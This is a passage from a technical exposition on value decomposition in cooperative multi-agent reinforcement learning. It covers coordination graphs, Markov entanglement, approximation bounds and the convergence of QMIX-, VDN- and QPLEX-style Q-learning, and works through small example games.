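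Teams using sparse graphs that met the condition reached the global optimum in all of these games. Teams using graphs with every arrow did too, but each learning step took longer than with the sparse graph. Teams without arrows often ended at a worse equilibrium.

The games satisfy the theorem's conditions almost by construction, so success with the sparse graph mainly confirms that the algorithm works as intended. The exception is ties. Two joint actions in the ring yield 14.1 and differ only in agent 4's action, so agent 4 faces the kind of tie that the convergence theorem rules out.

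### Traffic signals and StarCraft

The two larger experiments go well beyond the theorem. One uses a simulated road network with nine traffic signals in a 3 by 3 grid, each observing only its own junction. Ding and colleagues took the coordination graph from the road map and used the greedy method to choose the order, which gave 20 of a possible 36 arrows. They added these arrows to QMIX and MAPPO, and ran each version with ten random seeds.

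Agents learned faster with either the sparse graph or the full one than with no arrows, but their final performance was only slightly better. Ding and colleagues suggest that agents who see so little of the traffic can't make much use of one another's actions. This seems plausible, and it means that the experiment provides little evidence about global optimality.

In the StarCraft experiment, where ten units face twelve, QMIX with a sparse graph (24 of 45 arrows) did better than plain QMIX, and QMIX with all 45 arrows did worse than both. In theory, the full graph guarantees the optimum for any coordination graph. Ding and colleagues think it may need many more samples to learn, which makes sense because agents must learn how to respond to up to nine other actions.

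The sparse graph's success is harder to interpret because nobody knows the true coordination graph of a StarCraft battle. Ding and colleagues drew the sparse graph by hand, and it looks like the traffic grid with a tenth agent attached. There is no evidence that it meets the theorem's condition for the real value function.

The combination of arrows with QMIX also departs from the proof. Each agent has a function $Q_i(s,a_i,a_{D_i})$, and the team value never falls when one of these rises. The agents maximise their own functions in order, which doesn't guarantee the best joint action. Suppose the team value is $Q_1+Q_2$, and $Q_1$ is 1 if agent 1 plays A and 0 if it plays B. Agent 2's best reply makes $Q_2$ equal to 0 after A and 5 after B. Agent 1 picks A and the team gets 1, although B would have led to 5. In the theorem, agent 1 takes later replies into account, but here it does so only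 if training happens to build their value into $Q_1$.

Ding and colleagues also compared their method with deep coordination graphs (DCG), which learn a value for each linked pair of agents and search for the best joint action with max-plus, an approximate method in which neighbours exchange messages. In the battle, DCG with a complete graph roughly matched QMIX with every arrow, and DCG with the hand-drawn graph did worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that max-plus becomes less accurate as edges are removed. That would be odd as a general pattern, because max-plus is exact on graphs without loops. The hand-drawn graph may instead leave out pairs of units that matter to each other.

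### Does it matter which arrows a team keeps?

In 2026, Chen, Ye and colleagues ran a fair test by comparing a well-chosen sparse graph with a random one that had the same number of arrows. Their heuristic merges agents into groups by proximity, up to a fixed number of arrows, and the groups can change as the agents move.

| Task | Arrows allowed, out of all possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, 5 agents | 4 of 10 | Heuristic and full graph about equal, both ahead of random arrows and none |
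| Aloha (sharing a radio channel), 10 agents | 10 of 45 | All similar by the end, heuristic and full graph learned fastest |
| Predator-Prey, 15 agents | 50 of 105 | Heuristic best, random arrows about equal to none, full graph worst |

Random arrows helped little or not at all in the first and last tasks, so the gains there came from connecting the right agents. The full graph did worst in Predator-Prey, as it did in the StarCraft battle, even though it can express every policy that the sparse graphs can.

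Chen, Ye and colleagues also tried a line of arrows in an exact version of the coordination game, without sampling or neural networks. With three agents, the line did about as well as no arrows, and the full graph did best. The 2025 theorem helps explain this. The game rewards the whole team for ending up in the same state, so agents 1 and 3 matter to each other directly, but a line has no arrow between them.

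## When does the team's value function really split into parts?

The theorem on action dependency graphs takes a coordination graph as given. People who know a task can often say which agents affect each other's immediate rewards. But the graph has to describe the lookahead $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which also includes later rewards, so the graph also depends on how the team's actions change the state.

Researchers use "value decomposition" to mean two things. An action split keeps the whole state $s$ in every term and divides up the joint action, as in $\sum Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)$, which makes the best joint action easier to find. A local-state split applies when each agent has its own state, such as a taxi's location, and writes the team's value as $V(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_iV_i(s_i)$. This makes the value function small enough to store and estimate. For ten taxis with 100 possible locations each, it replaces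 $10^{20}$ numbers with 1,000.

Splitting the reward alone achieves neither. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) writes the reward as a weighted sum of components and decomposes the value function to match. This decomposition exists for any fixed policy because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. But each component's value may depend on every agent's state and action.

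### When the value splits over actions

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues give a condition under which a coordination graph with edge set $E$ is exact. The reward and the transition probabilities must both be sums over its edges:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}r_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j),\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}P_{ij}(s'\mid s,a_i,a_j).$$

To prove that this is enough, take any function $V$ on the states, substitute both sums into the lookahead and collect the terms for each edge:

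$$Q^V(s,a)=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\Big[r_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{ij}(s'\mid s,a_i,a_j)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Each bracket depends only on the state and two agents' actions. Since $V$ was arbitrary, the same graph works for the optimal policy and every policy the team follows while learning.

In the decomposable games of Dou and colleagues, which are the case without edges, the reward and the transition probabilities are each a sum with one term per agent. The lookahead is therefore additive for every $V$, and their convergence result for Q-learning relies on this.

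The condition is also necessary if the split has to hold for every $V$. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) prove this in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* for games in which each player has its own reward, and the argument is simpler for a team. Setting $V=0$ leaves only the reward, so the reward must split. If $V$ is instead 1 in one state $s'$ and 0 everywhere else, the lookahead is $r(s,a)+\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)$. Since the reward already splits, the probability of reaching $s'$ must split too if $\gamma>0$.

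A team only encounters the value functions of actual policies. Park and colleagues show that in their games, requiring a split under every policy leads to the same conditions as requiring one for every $V$, except in degenerate cases. If all rewards are zero, for example, every policy has value zero and the lookahead splits whatever the transitions are. The action dependency graph theorem requires less, because it only uses the split at the policy where learning stops.

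### What it means for transition probabilities to add up

Suppose the transition probability is a sum of non-negative terms, one per agent, $P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_iF_i(s'\mid s,a_i)$. Summing $F_i$ over all next states gives agent $i$'s share of the total probability. The shares add up to 1 for every joint action, and agent $i$'s action can affect only its own share, so that share must be a number $w_i(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action.

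Park and colleagues point out that such transitions work as if the environment picked one agent at random, choosing agent $i$ with probability $w_i(s)$, and that agent's action alone determined the whole system's next state. In one of their examples, a fashion trend moves in the direction chosen by one randomly picked influencer. Turn-based games also fit, because in each state $w_i(s) = 1$ for the player whose turn it is.

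Most teams don't work this way. If three robots each control only their own movement, the next state consists of all three positions, and its probability is the product $P_1(s_1'\mid s_1,a_1)\,P_2(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)\,P_3(s_3'\mid s_3,a_3)$. If each robot's action affects its factor, no sum of terms that each involve two robots can equal this product. So even a graph that joins every pair of robots fails the condition, although the robots don't interfere with each other.

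### Two independent switches

Suppose two agents each control a switch. If an agent chooses "on", its switch is on in the next state with probability 0.9. If it chooses "off", that probability is 0.1. The next state is worth 1 if both switches are on and 0 otherwise. There is no immediate reward, and we omit the discount for simplicity.

| Actions | Expected value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
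| on, on | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| on, off | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| off, on | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| off, off | 0.01 | −0.15 |

In an additive function, the values in the first and last rows must have the same sum as the values in the two middle rows. Here the sums are 0.82 and 0.18, which differ by 0.64. The absolute errors of any additive approximation must therefore total at least 0.64 across the four rows, so the largest error is at least 0.16.

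For any values $V$ of the next state, the gap is

$$(0.9-0.1)^2\,\big[V(\text{on,on})+V(\text{off,off})-V(\text{on,off})-V(\text{off,on})\big].$$

The bracket is zero if $V$ is a sum of one term per switch. For example, if each switch that is on were worth 1, the four expected values would be 1.8, 1, 1 and 0.2, which an additive function fits exactly. So when agents' local states move independently and the next state's value is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's local state, the expected value is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's current action.

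If the reward is also a sum of local terms $r_i(s_i,a_i)$, both splits hold at every step of value iteration from $V=0$. Each application of $T$ turns a sum of local functions into another such sum, because every agent can maximise its own term separately. The limit $V^*$ is therefore also a sum of local functions, and the team problem is $n$ separate problems.

The additive fit in the table is inaccurate, but it still ranks "on, on" first. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023), which uses an additive Q-function to learn about treatments from existing patient data, identifies situations in which this kind of bias doesn't lead to worse decisions. In its experiments, the approach was especially useful when data were limited, as one would expect, since an additive function has far fewer numbers to estimate. The bias can still lead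 the team to a worse choice at an earlier step, as it did for VDN in the two-step game. If the team were offered a certain 0.7 instead of the switches, it would take the offer and lose 0.11.

### How a few local interactions spread

Real systems often have a lot of structure, but it isn't additive. A factored MDP describes the state as a list of variables, and the next value of each variable depends directly on only a few others. The transition probability is the product of each variable's conditional probability, and the reward is a sum of local terms.

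*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* uses a network of computers as its running example. In one version, four machines form a one-way ring, and each machine's chance of failing depends on its own current state and that of the machine before it. The owner earns money for each working machine. A rebooted machine always works at the next step. Without a reboot, its chance of working at the next step is 0.95 if it and the previous machine both work now, 0.475 if only the previous machine has failed, 0.0475 if only the machine itself has failed, and 0.0238 if both have failed.

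In the original example, a single administrator reboots at most one machine at a time. Suppose instead that each machine has its own agent. The reward then has no interactions, and each reboot directly affects one machine. But consider machine 2 when all four machines have failed and nobody reboots anything after the current step:

| Who reboots now | Chance that machine 2 works two steps later |
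|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.95 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.49 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.04 |

The first and last rows add up to 0.99 but the middle rows add up to 0.56, so the value function needs a term that joins agents 1 and 2. Rebooting machine 2 is worth much more if machine 1 also works, since a failed predecessor is likely to bring machine 2 down again. A machine's chance of working three steps from now depends jointly on three agents' current actions, and its chance of working four steps from now depends jointly on all four agents' actions. A sparse network with only local rewards can therefore have a value function in which every agent interacts with every other.

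Koller (2013) also argues, more generally, in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* that the value function doesn't keep the structure of the process, but that a sum of functions, each of a few variables, can often approximate it well. Discounting is one reason this works. Suppose there are hundreds of machines in the ring, each agent looks only at its own machine, and a working machine earns 1 per step with $\gamma=0.9$. Machines more than 50 places away can affect a given machine only after more than 50 steps, which changes its value by less than 0.05 out of a possible 10. For machines more than 20 places away, the limit is about 1.1. This reasoning fails if agents react to the whole state, because a distant failure can then change a nearby agent's action immediately.

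Guestrin and colleagues therefore choose to approximate the value function $V$ as a weighted sum of basis functions, each of which covers only a few variables. The expected value of a basis function one step ahead depends only on the agents and variables that directly influence the variables it covers. If each basis function covers one machine in the ring, each lookahead term involves only one agent, so the coordination graph has no edges. If each covers two neighbouring machines, the graph is a ring.

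In their method, the system's dynamics and the chosen basis functions determine the coordination graph. The graph is exact for the approximate value function, so variable elimination finds the best action according to that function, though it may not be the best according to the true one. The same caution applies to a graph drawn from a road map, as in Ding and colleagues' traffic experiment. Adjacency between junctions is a reasonable guide to which signals should coordinate, but congestion spreads further, so signals at non-adjacent junctions also interact in the value function.

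### Markov entanglement

Local-state splits have an exact condition of their own. It comes from the idea of Markov entanglement, which dates from 2025 and borrows its definition from quantum physics. The condition concerns a fixed policy, which turns the team's decision problem into a Markov chain. Take two agents, A and B, with local states $x_A$ and $x_B$. (If rewards depend on actions, each local state also includes the agent's current action.) The chain is separable if its transition probabilities have the form

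$$P(x_A',x_B'\mid x_A,x_B)=\sum_jc_j\,P_A^{(j)}(x_A'\mid x_A)\,P_B^{(j)}(x_B'\mid x_B),\qquad\sum_jc_j=1,$$

where each $P_A^{(j)}$ and $P_B^{(j)}$ is the transition matrix of a single agent. The coefficients $c_j$ may be negative. A chain that has no such form is entangled.

Each product in the sum describes two agents who move independently, but the mixture can make their moves depend on each other. If a shared coin decides whether both agents stay or both move, the chain is separable with $c_1=c_2=1/2$. If a repairer can fix only one machine at a time and always fixes A first, the chain is entangled, because B's chance of repair depends on whether A has failed.

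To see that separability is sufficient, add up the formula over all of B's next states. Each $P_B^{(j)}$ sums to 1, which leaves

$$\bar P_A(x_A'\mid x_A)=\sum_jc_j\,P_A^{(j)}(x_A'\mid x_A).$$

Agent A's next state therefore depends only on its own current state, even though its moves may be correlated with B's. Let $V_A$ be the expected discounted sum of A's local reward $r_A(x_A)$ under $\bar P_A$, and let $V_B$ be the corresponding sum for B. Then $V_A+V_B$ satisfies the Bellman equation for the team's policy. That equation has only one solution, so $V_A+V_B$ is the team's value.

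Separability is necessary if the value has to split for every pair of local rewards, with each agent's part depending only on its own state and reward. Set B's reward to zero. The team's value is then $V_A(x_A)$, and its Bellman equation is

$$V_A(x_A)=r_A(x_A)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_A(x_A')\mid x_A,x_B\big].$$

Everything else in the equation is independent of $x_B$, so if $\gamma>0$, the expectation must be too. Any function of A's local state is the value function $V_A$ for some reward $r_A$. We can therefore choose $r_A$ so that $V_A$ is 1 in a single local state and 0 elsewhere. The expectation is then the probability that A moves to that state, so this probability cannot depend on $x_B$. The same argument applies to B.

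Finally, to recover the separable form, we subtract $\bar P_A(x_A'\mid x_A)\,\bar P_B(x_B'\mid x_B)$ from the true transition probabilities. The remainder sums to zero over either agent's next state, so it is a combination of products of differences between single-agent transition matrices. Multiplying out these products gives the separable form, sometimes with negative coefficients.

The requirement that each part depend only on its own agent's reward is essential here. Suppose B's state never changes, and at each step A's state either copies B's or stays the same, with equal probability. This chain is entangled, but the team's value still splits for every pair of local rewards, because B's part can include the portion of A's future reward that depends on B's state.

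### Nearly separable teams

Most useful policies entangle the agents to some degree, and the size of the error depends on how far the chain is from a separable one. Let $\varepsilon_i$ measure how much the other agents can shift agent $i$'s next state: whatever the others' states are, replacing the true distribution with some fixed $P_i(x_i'\mid x_i)$ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $\varepsilon_i$. Suppose local rewards lie between 0 and 1, and compute each $V_i$ as if agent $i$ followed $P_i$ on its own. Since $V_i$ varies by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, each step adds an error of at most $\gamma\varepsilon_i/(1-\gamma)$. Summing these errors over time with discounting, and then over agents, gives

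$$\Big|V^\pi(x)-\sum_iV_i(x_i)\Big|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i .$$

With two agents, $\varepsilon_i=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the error is at most 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 198 on a scale from 0 to 200, which is too loose to be useful.

The best-known result concerns index policies, which are common when many similar agents compete for a limited resource. Suppose a company has $N$ machines and can service 30% of them each day. An index policy gives each machine a priority score based on its own state and services those with the highest scores. The machines affect one another only through the cut-off, the lowest score that still gets service. For a widely used class of these policies, the error of the local-state split grows only in proportion to $\sqrt N$.

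The intuition comes from the law of large numbers. If the population settles into a stable mix of states, the share of machines in each state fluctuates by roughly $1/\sqrt N$, so the cut-off hardly moves. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is then also of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the sum of all $N$ is of order $\sqrt N$. The total value grows in proportion to $N$, so the relative error shrinks. Going from 100 machines to 10,000 multiplies the total value by about 100 but the error by only about 10.

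These results are about evaluating a policy, and a policy that is easy to evaluate may still be bad. For example, if the machines break down independently and the company never services them, the chain is exactly separable and the value splits perfectly. The $\sqrt N$ result shows that a sum of local functions can accurately estimate an index policy's value in a large system, but not that the policy is close to optimal.

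### What does an approximate split cost?

Suppose the team has a decomposed function $\hat Q$ that differs from the optimal $Q^*$ by at most $e$ in every state and for every joint action. Let $\pi$ choose the joint action that maximises $\hat Q$, and let $a^*(s)$ be a truly optimal joint action. Then

$$Q^*(s,\pi(s))\ge\hat Q(s,\pi(s))-e\ge\hat Q(s,a^*(s))-e\ge Q^*(s,a^*(s))-2e=V^*(s)-2e .$$

The left side is $T_\pi V^*(s)$, so a single step with $\pi$ loses at most $2e$. Applying $T_\pi$ again preserves the inequality and shrinks the earlier loss by $\gamma$, so the losses add up to at most $2e(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$. In the limit,

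$$V^\pi\ge V^*-\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, so this is a useful guarantee.

A team can lose as much as the bound allows. Suppose a single state repeats forever, and one joint action gives a reward of 0.02 while another gives none. Their optimal values are 2 and 1.98. If $\hat Q$ assigns both a value of 1.99, its error is only 0.01, but the team may always choose the action with no reward and lose 2. More often, the loss is smaller than the bound. In the two-switch game, which lasts one step, the additive fit has an error of 0.16, so the bound allows a loss of 0.32, but the team chooses the right action and loses nothing.

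The bound depends on the largest error, so a small average error is not enough. This is why *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* fits its weights by minimising the largest error instead of the more usual sum of squared errors. The team must also find the joint action that maximises $\hat Q$. If the action it finds can fall short of the maximum by $\delta$, the bound becomes $(2e+\delta)/(1-\gamma)$. With individual functions or variable elimination, $\delta$ is zero, but agents who improve their actions one at a time can stop at a joint action that none of them can improve alone, and $\delta$ may then be large.

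The guarantee is much weaker if the decomposition is accurate only for the value of the current policy, which is the kind of accuracy that low entanglement provides. Suppose that in every round of policy iteration, $\hat Q$ is within $e$ of $Q^\pi$, and the team switches to the policy $\pi'$ that maximises $\hat Q$. The argument above, with $V^\pi$ in place of $V^*$, gives $V^{\pi'}\ge V^\pi-2e/(1-\gamma)$, so one round cannot do much harm. One more application of $T_{\pi'}$ gives

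$$V^{\pi'}\ge TV^\pi-\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the old policy was at most $d$ below the optimum, the new one is therefore at most $\gamma d+2e/(1-\gamma)$ below it. Over many rounds, this bound converges to $2e/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 200 for $e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be more than 100 below the optimum, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even this bound assumes the decomposition stays accurate as the policy changes, but a new policy may make the agents more interdependent than the old one did.

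## Does Q-learning with a decomposed value function still converge to the optimum?

The bounds at the end of the last section start from a decomposed function that someone has already found. VDN and QMIX have to learn theirs by Q-learning, which repeatedly replaces each estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. With a full table of states and joint actions, each round applies the Bellman optimality operator. Written for $Q$, it is the one-step lookahead $Q^V$ on the best next values:

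$$TQ=Q^V\quad\text{with}\quad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

This version of $T$ is a contraction for the same reason as before, so a full table converges to $Q^*$. A decomposed function usually cannot represent $TQ$ exactly, so the learner picks the function in its class with the smallest squared error on the data. This fitting step is a projection, $\Pi$, and one round of learning is $Q_{k+1}=\Pi TQ_k$. Bellman's contraction argument applies to $T$ but does not account for $\Pi$.

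### How much can the projection enlarge an error?

The argument would extend to $\Pi T$ if the projection never enlarged the largest gap between two tables. Additive functions fail this test. Take one state and two agents with $n$ actions each, and let $Y_{ij}$ be the target for the joint action $(i,j)$. (In this section $n$ counts actions and $N$ counts agents.) If the data cover all joint actions equally, the additive fit $u_i+v_j$ minimises $\sum_{i,j}(Y_{ij}-u_i-v_j)^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero means that the errors must sum to zero in every row and every column. The solution is

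$$\hat Y_{ij}=R_i+C_j-M,$$

where $R_i$ is the mean of row $i$, $C_j$ the mean of column $j$ and $M$ the mean of the whole table.

Each fitted value is therefore a weighted sum of all $n^2$ targets:

- The cell's own target has weight $(2n-1)/n^2$.
- The $2(n-1)$ other cells in its row and column have weight $(n-1)/n^2$ each.
- The remaining $(n-1)^2$ cells have weight $-1/n^2$ each.

The weights add up to 1, but some are negative, so their absolute values add up to more:

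$$\frac{3(n-1)^2+2n-1}{n^2}.$$

Because the projection is linear, this is the largest factor by which it can increase the gap between two tables. The factor is 1.5 for two actions and 2.28 for five, and it approaches 3 as $n$ grows. Suppose two 2 by 2 tables differ by 1, 1, 1 and −1. The mean difference is 1 in the first row, 1 in the first column and 0.5 overall, so the fits differ by 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 in the first cell.

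For two actions, the full update $\Pi T$ is still a contraction if $\gamma<2/3$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the calculation only shows that an error grows by at most 35% per round, which doesn't prove convergence. Learning may still converge, because the differences that $T$ produces may never be the worst case for $\Pi$. In the decomposable games of Dou and colleagues, $TQ$ is already additive, so $\Pi$ leaves it unchanged and the original proof holds.

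The proof also holds if the team only evaluates a fixed policy. Least squares never enlarges the average squared gap, weighted by how often each case occurs in the data. If the data follow the policy's long-run behaviour, averaging over the next state and action doesn't enlarge that gap either, and discounting shrinks it. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) uses a projected Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with average instead of discounted rewards. But Q-learning also maximises over actions, which can enlarge the average squared gap.

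### The best joint action can get the lowest score

Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. They receive a shared payoff of 8 if both choose A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. The table compares the additive fit with two monotone fits that QMIX can represent. All three fits weight the nine joint actions equally.

| Joint actions | Payoff | Additive fit | Monotone fit, A ranked last | Monotone fit, A ranked first |
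|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A (1) | 8 | −6.22 | −8 | 8 |
| Only one chooses A (4) | −12 | −4.89 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A (4) | 0 | −3.56 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

The additive fit gives the best joint action the lowest value, so greedy agents avoid A and earn 0 instead of 8. More data wouldn't help, since the fit is already the exact least-squares solution.

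With QMIX, the monotone fit that ranks A first has a smaller error on this table than the one that ranks A last, and it leads the team to 8. Training can still settle on the fit that ranks A last because it is a local minimum. Any small change to it still ranks A last, and no fit with that ranking has a smaller error. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains QMIX's failure on payoffs like these differently, arguing that a better estimate for the best joint action would require worse estimates for several others and so increase the total error. That argument fails for this table, but it would hold if each agent had a fourth action that gave the same payoffs as B and C. The errors would then be 343 for ranking A last and 518 for ranking it first.

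*Weighted QMIX* changes the projection by giving some joint actions more weight in the squared error. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some weighting always lets the agents' separate greedy choices recover the optimal policy. The obvious weighting puts most of the weight on the optimal joint action, but this requires knowing that action, so practical versions judge which action it is with a second network that estimates the optimal values. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports games in which no setting of the method's weight parameter makes the optimal action a stable point.

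### When do the estimates diverge?

Errors can feed back into later targets only when a game has more than one step. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies this feedback with fitted Q-iteration. In each round, the learner uses its current function to compute a target $y$ for every case in its dataset, then fits a new function to all the targets.

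Their analysis of additive functions makes three assumptions about the data. There is enough of it to replace averages with expectations, the agents who collected it acted independently, and they gave every action a positive probability. Each agent's observation must also reveal the full state. The new individual functions then have a closed form:

$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a_i]-\frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid s],$$

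plus terms that cancel when the functions are added up. For two agents and uniform data, the sum is $R_i+C_j-M$ again. The first term is the average target when agent $i$ plays $a_i$ and its teammates behave as they did in the data. The second is a baseline that doesn't affect the agent's choice but keeps the total right. If every joint action has a target of 1, for instance, each agent gets a share of $1/N$.

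Wang and colleagues then give a two-state game in which the values diverge from any starting point. In the first state, the team earns 1 and stays there if both agents choose A, earns nothing and stays there if they choose different actions, and earns nothing and moves to a dead end if both choose B. Always choosing A is optimal and worth $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Let $V$ be the current estimate for the first state, and let the dead end have its correct value of 0. The targets are $1+\gamma V$ for (A,A), $\gamma V$ for the two mixed choices and 0 for (B,B). With uniform data, the additive fit for (A,A) is

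$$V_{\text{new}}=\tfrac34+\tfrac54\gamma V.$$

If $\gamma>4/5$, the factor multiplying $V$ exceeds 1 and the estimate grows without limit. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a start at 0, it passes the true value of 10 in round 9 and reaches about 780,000 by round 100. Fitting the low value at (B,B), where the team would lose all future reward, makes the additive form overestimate the value of (A,A). The greedy choice is still right in every round, but the inflated value can lead to errors in earlier decisions that depend on it. For smaller $\gamma$, the estimate converges to the wrong value. With $\gamma=0.7$, it settles at 6 instead of 3.33.

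Wang and colleagues also trained VDN on this game, and its values diverged too. But a neural network doesn't complete a full fit in each round, which can help or hurt convergence. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives single-agent examples with only one action. In one, full projected updates diverge, while ordinary Q-learning steps reach the fixed point immediately. In another, the full updates shrink the error by a tenth per round, but Q-learning with a large step size multiplies it by −4.

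### Data from the current policy

The picture improves if the team collects its data with nearly greedy behaviour. Suppose each agent in the two-state game plays B with probability $q$ and A otherwise. The update becomes

$$V_{\text{new}}=(1-q^2)+\gamma(1+q^2)V.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, this converges whenever $q$ is below one third. For $q=0.05$ the limit is 10.2, close to the true value of 10. Joint choices of B are now rare, so little of the fit's limited flexibility goes to matching them.

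Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if each agent explores with a small enough probability, the additive update has at least one fixed point whose greedy policy is optimal. They construct a box of value functions that all have the optimal greedy policy and show that updates from inside the box stay inside, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point there. The proof does not show that updates starting outside the box ever reach it.

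The payoffs 8, −12 and 0 show why this is a serious limit. By the closed form, an agent ranks its actions by their average target against its teammates' behaviour in the data. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, then A averages $8p-12(1-p)$, while B and C average $-12p$, so A is better only if $p>3/8$. Uniform play gives $p=1/3$, which is slightly too low. A team that already prefers A will keep preferring it, but a team that prefers B and explores 10% of the time plays A only about 3% of the time and keeps avoiding it. With additive functions and on-policy data, each fit amounts to all agents simultaneously best-responding to the others' current behaviour. The team can therefore get stuck in the same way as with agent-by-agent improvement, but without the protection that taking turns gives.

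### Full IGM functions and QPLEX

If the class contains every table that $T$ can produce, the projection adds no error, $\Pi TQ=TQ$, and the convergence proof is the same as for a full table. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that fitted Q-iteration over the full IGM class converges to the optimal value function from any start. They still need every agent's observation to reveal the state and every joint action to have positive probability in the data, but the agents no longer have to collect the data independently.

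Like Son and colleagues, they require the sets of maximisers to be equal, which can exclude tables with tied best joint actions. If (A,A) and (B,B) tie for best, no pair of individual rankings has exactly those two joint actions as its maximisers, so the class doesn't contain the table. Requiring only that the individual greedy choices form *some* best joint action, with a fixed rule for ties, removes the problem.

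QPLEX is a network design that can represent the full class. It writes the team's function as

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\sum_i\lambda_i(s,a)\,A_i(s,a_i),\qquad\lambda_i>0.$$

Here $A_i$ is 0 for agent $i$'s favourite action and negative for the others, so the joint action made of these favourites always maximises $Q$. The weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action, a dependence QMIX lacks. For the game above, set $V=8$ and let each $A_i$ be 0 for A and −1 for B and C. When one agent departs from A, a weight of 20 on that agent gives −12. When both depart, weights of 4 each give 0. QMIX cannot represent this table exactly, because A is an agent's best choice when the other plays A and its worst when the other plays B.

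This flexibility requires the function that multiplies the $A_i$ to encode a value for every joint action. The decomposition therefore makes the maximum easier to find, but it doesn't reduce how much there is to learn.

The theorem also assumes that each round finds the best fit in the entire class, which is hard. In the same game, a fit that ranks A first for both agents has no error. If both agents rank B first, the best fit has a squared error of 32. If only one of them changes to A, the error rises to 205, because (A,B) must then get the highest value although its reward is −12. Fitting can therefore get trapped at (B,B) too, since changing one agent's ranking at a time raises the error before it can fall to zero. This may help explain why *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* finds several suboptimal stable points in QPLEX, even though the theorem guarantees global convergence for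 the class QPLEX represents.

The larger class seems to help in experiments. Wang and colleagues trained VDN, QPLEX and QTRAN (which approximates the IGM condition with penalties) on fixed datasets from nine StarCraft maps, adding the full state to each agent's observation to match their theory. QPLEX and QTRAN did well and VDN did poorly. The datasets came from an earlier VDN training run and mixed many old policies, and this kind of data can cause divergence, as the earlier example shows.

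*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the values these methods learned in a version of the game that pays 12 for (A,A). QMIX learned −12 for (A,A) and about 0 for the joint actions without A, so it earned 0. QPLEX learned the correct 12 for (A,A). It also learned about −44 for (B,B), which pays 0, but this error does no harm in a Bellman update because only the highest value passes back to earlier states.

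### Do Shapley values restore the contraction?

Several later papers offer convergence proofs for decomposed learning, so it is worth checking what replaces the missing property of the projection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SHAQ*, start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each player its average contribution over all orders in which the group could form. They assume that two separate groups of agents can always achieve at least as much together as apart. Their Shapley-Bellman operator gives agent $i$ a weighted share of the team's target:

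$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow w_i(s,a_i)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_j\max_{a_j}Q_j(s',a_j)\Big]-b_i(s).$$

Their theorem requires $\sum_i\max_{a_i}w_i(s,a_i)<1/\gamma$ in every state. With fixed weights, this condition makes errors shrink, because the agents' shares multiply an error in the next state's total by at most $\gamma$ times the sum. Greedy actions have weight $1/N$, so the sum is at least 1, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it must stay below about 1.01. The practical algorithm stays within this narrow range by never giving other actions a weight above $1/N$.

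A second condition is more of a problem, because it can hold only if all joint actions in a state have the same value. It requires $Q_i(s,a_i)=w_i(s,a_i)\,Q^*(s,a)-b_i(s)$ for every agent, with positive weights, non-negative $b_i$ and $\sum_i b_i/w_i=0$. Non-negative terms add up to zero only if each is zero, so every $b_i$ is zero and $Q^*(s,a)=Q_i(s,a_i)/w_i(s,a_i)$, which depends on agent $i$'s action alone. This holds for every agent, so changing the agents' actions one at a time never changes $Q^*$.

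The earlier game shows the conflict if we add 12 to every payoff to meet the paper's requirement of non-negative rewards. Agent 1's value for A would have to equal both 20 times a positive weight, when its partner plays A, and 0, when its partner plays B. The authors may intend $Q^*$ to assume that teammates play their best actions, which would avoid the contradiction. But the operator's target uses the reward for the joint action actually taken, so the proof would need a further step.

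### Removing the monotonicity constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues drop QMIX's constraint and let the mixing network combine the individual values in any way. The network can then fit a payoff table perfectly even when the actions that the agents individually rank highest form the wrong joint action. They claim that nearly greedy exploration makes all such solutions unstable, so training moves to solutions that satisfy IGM.

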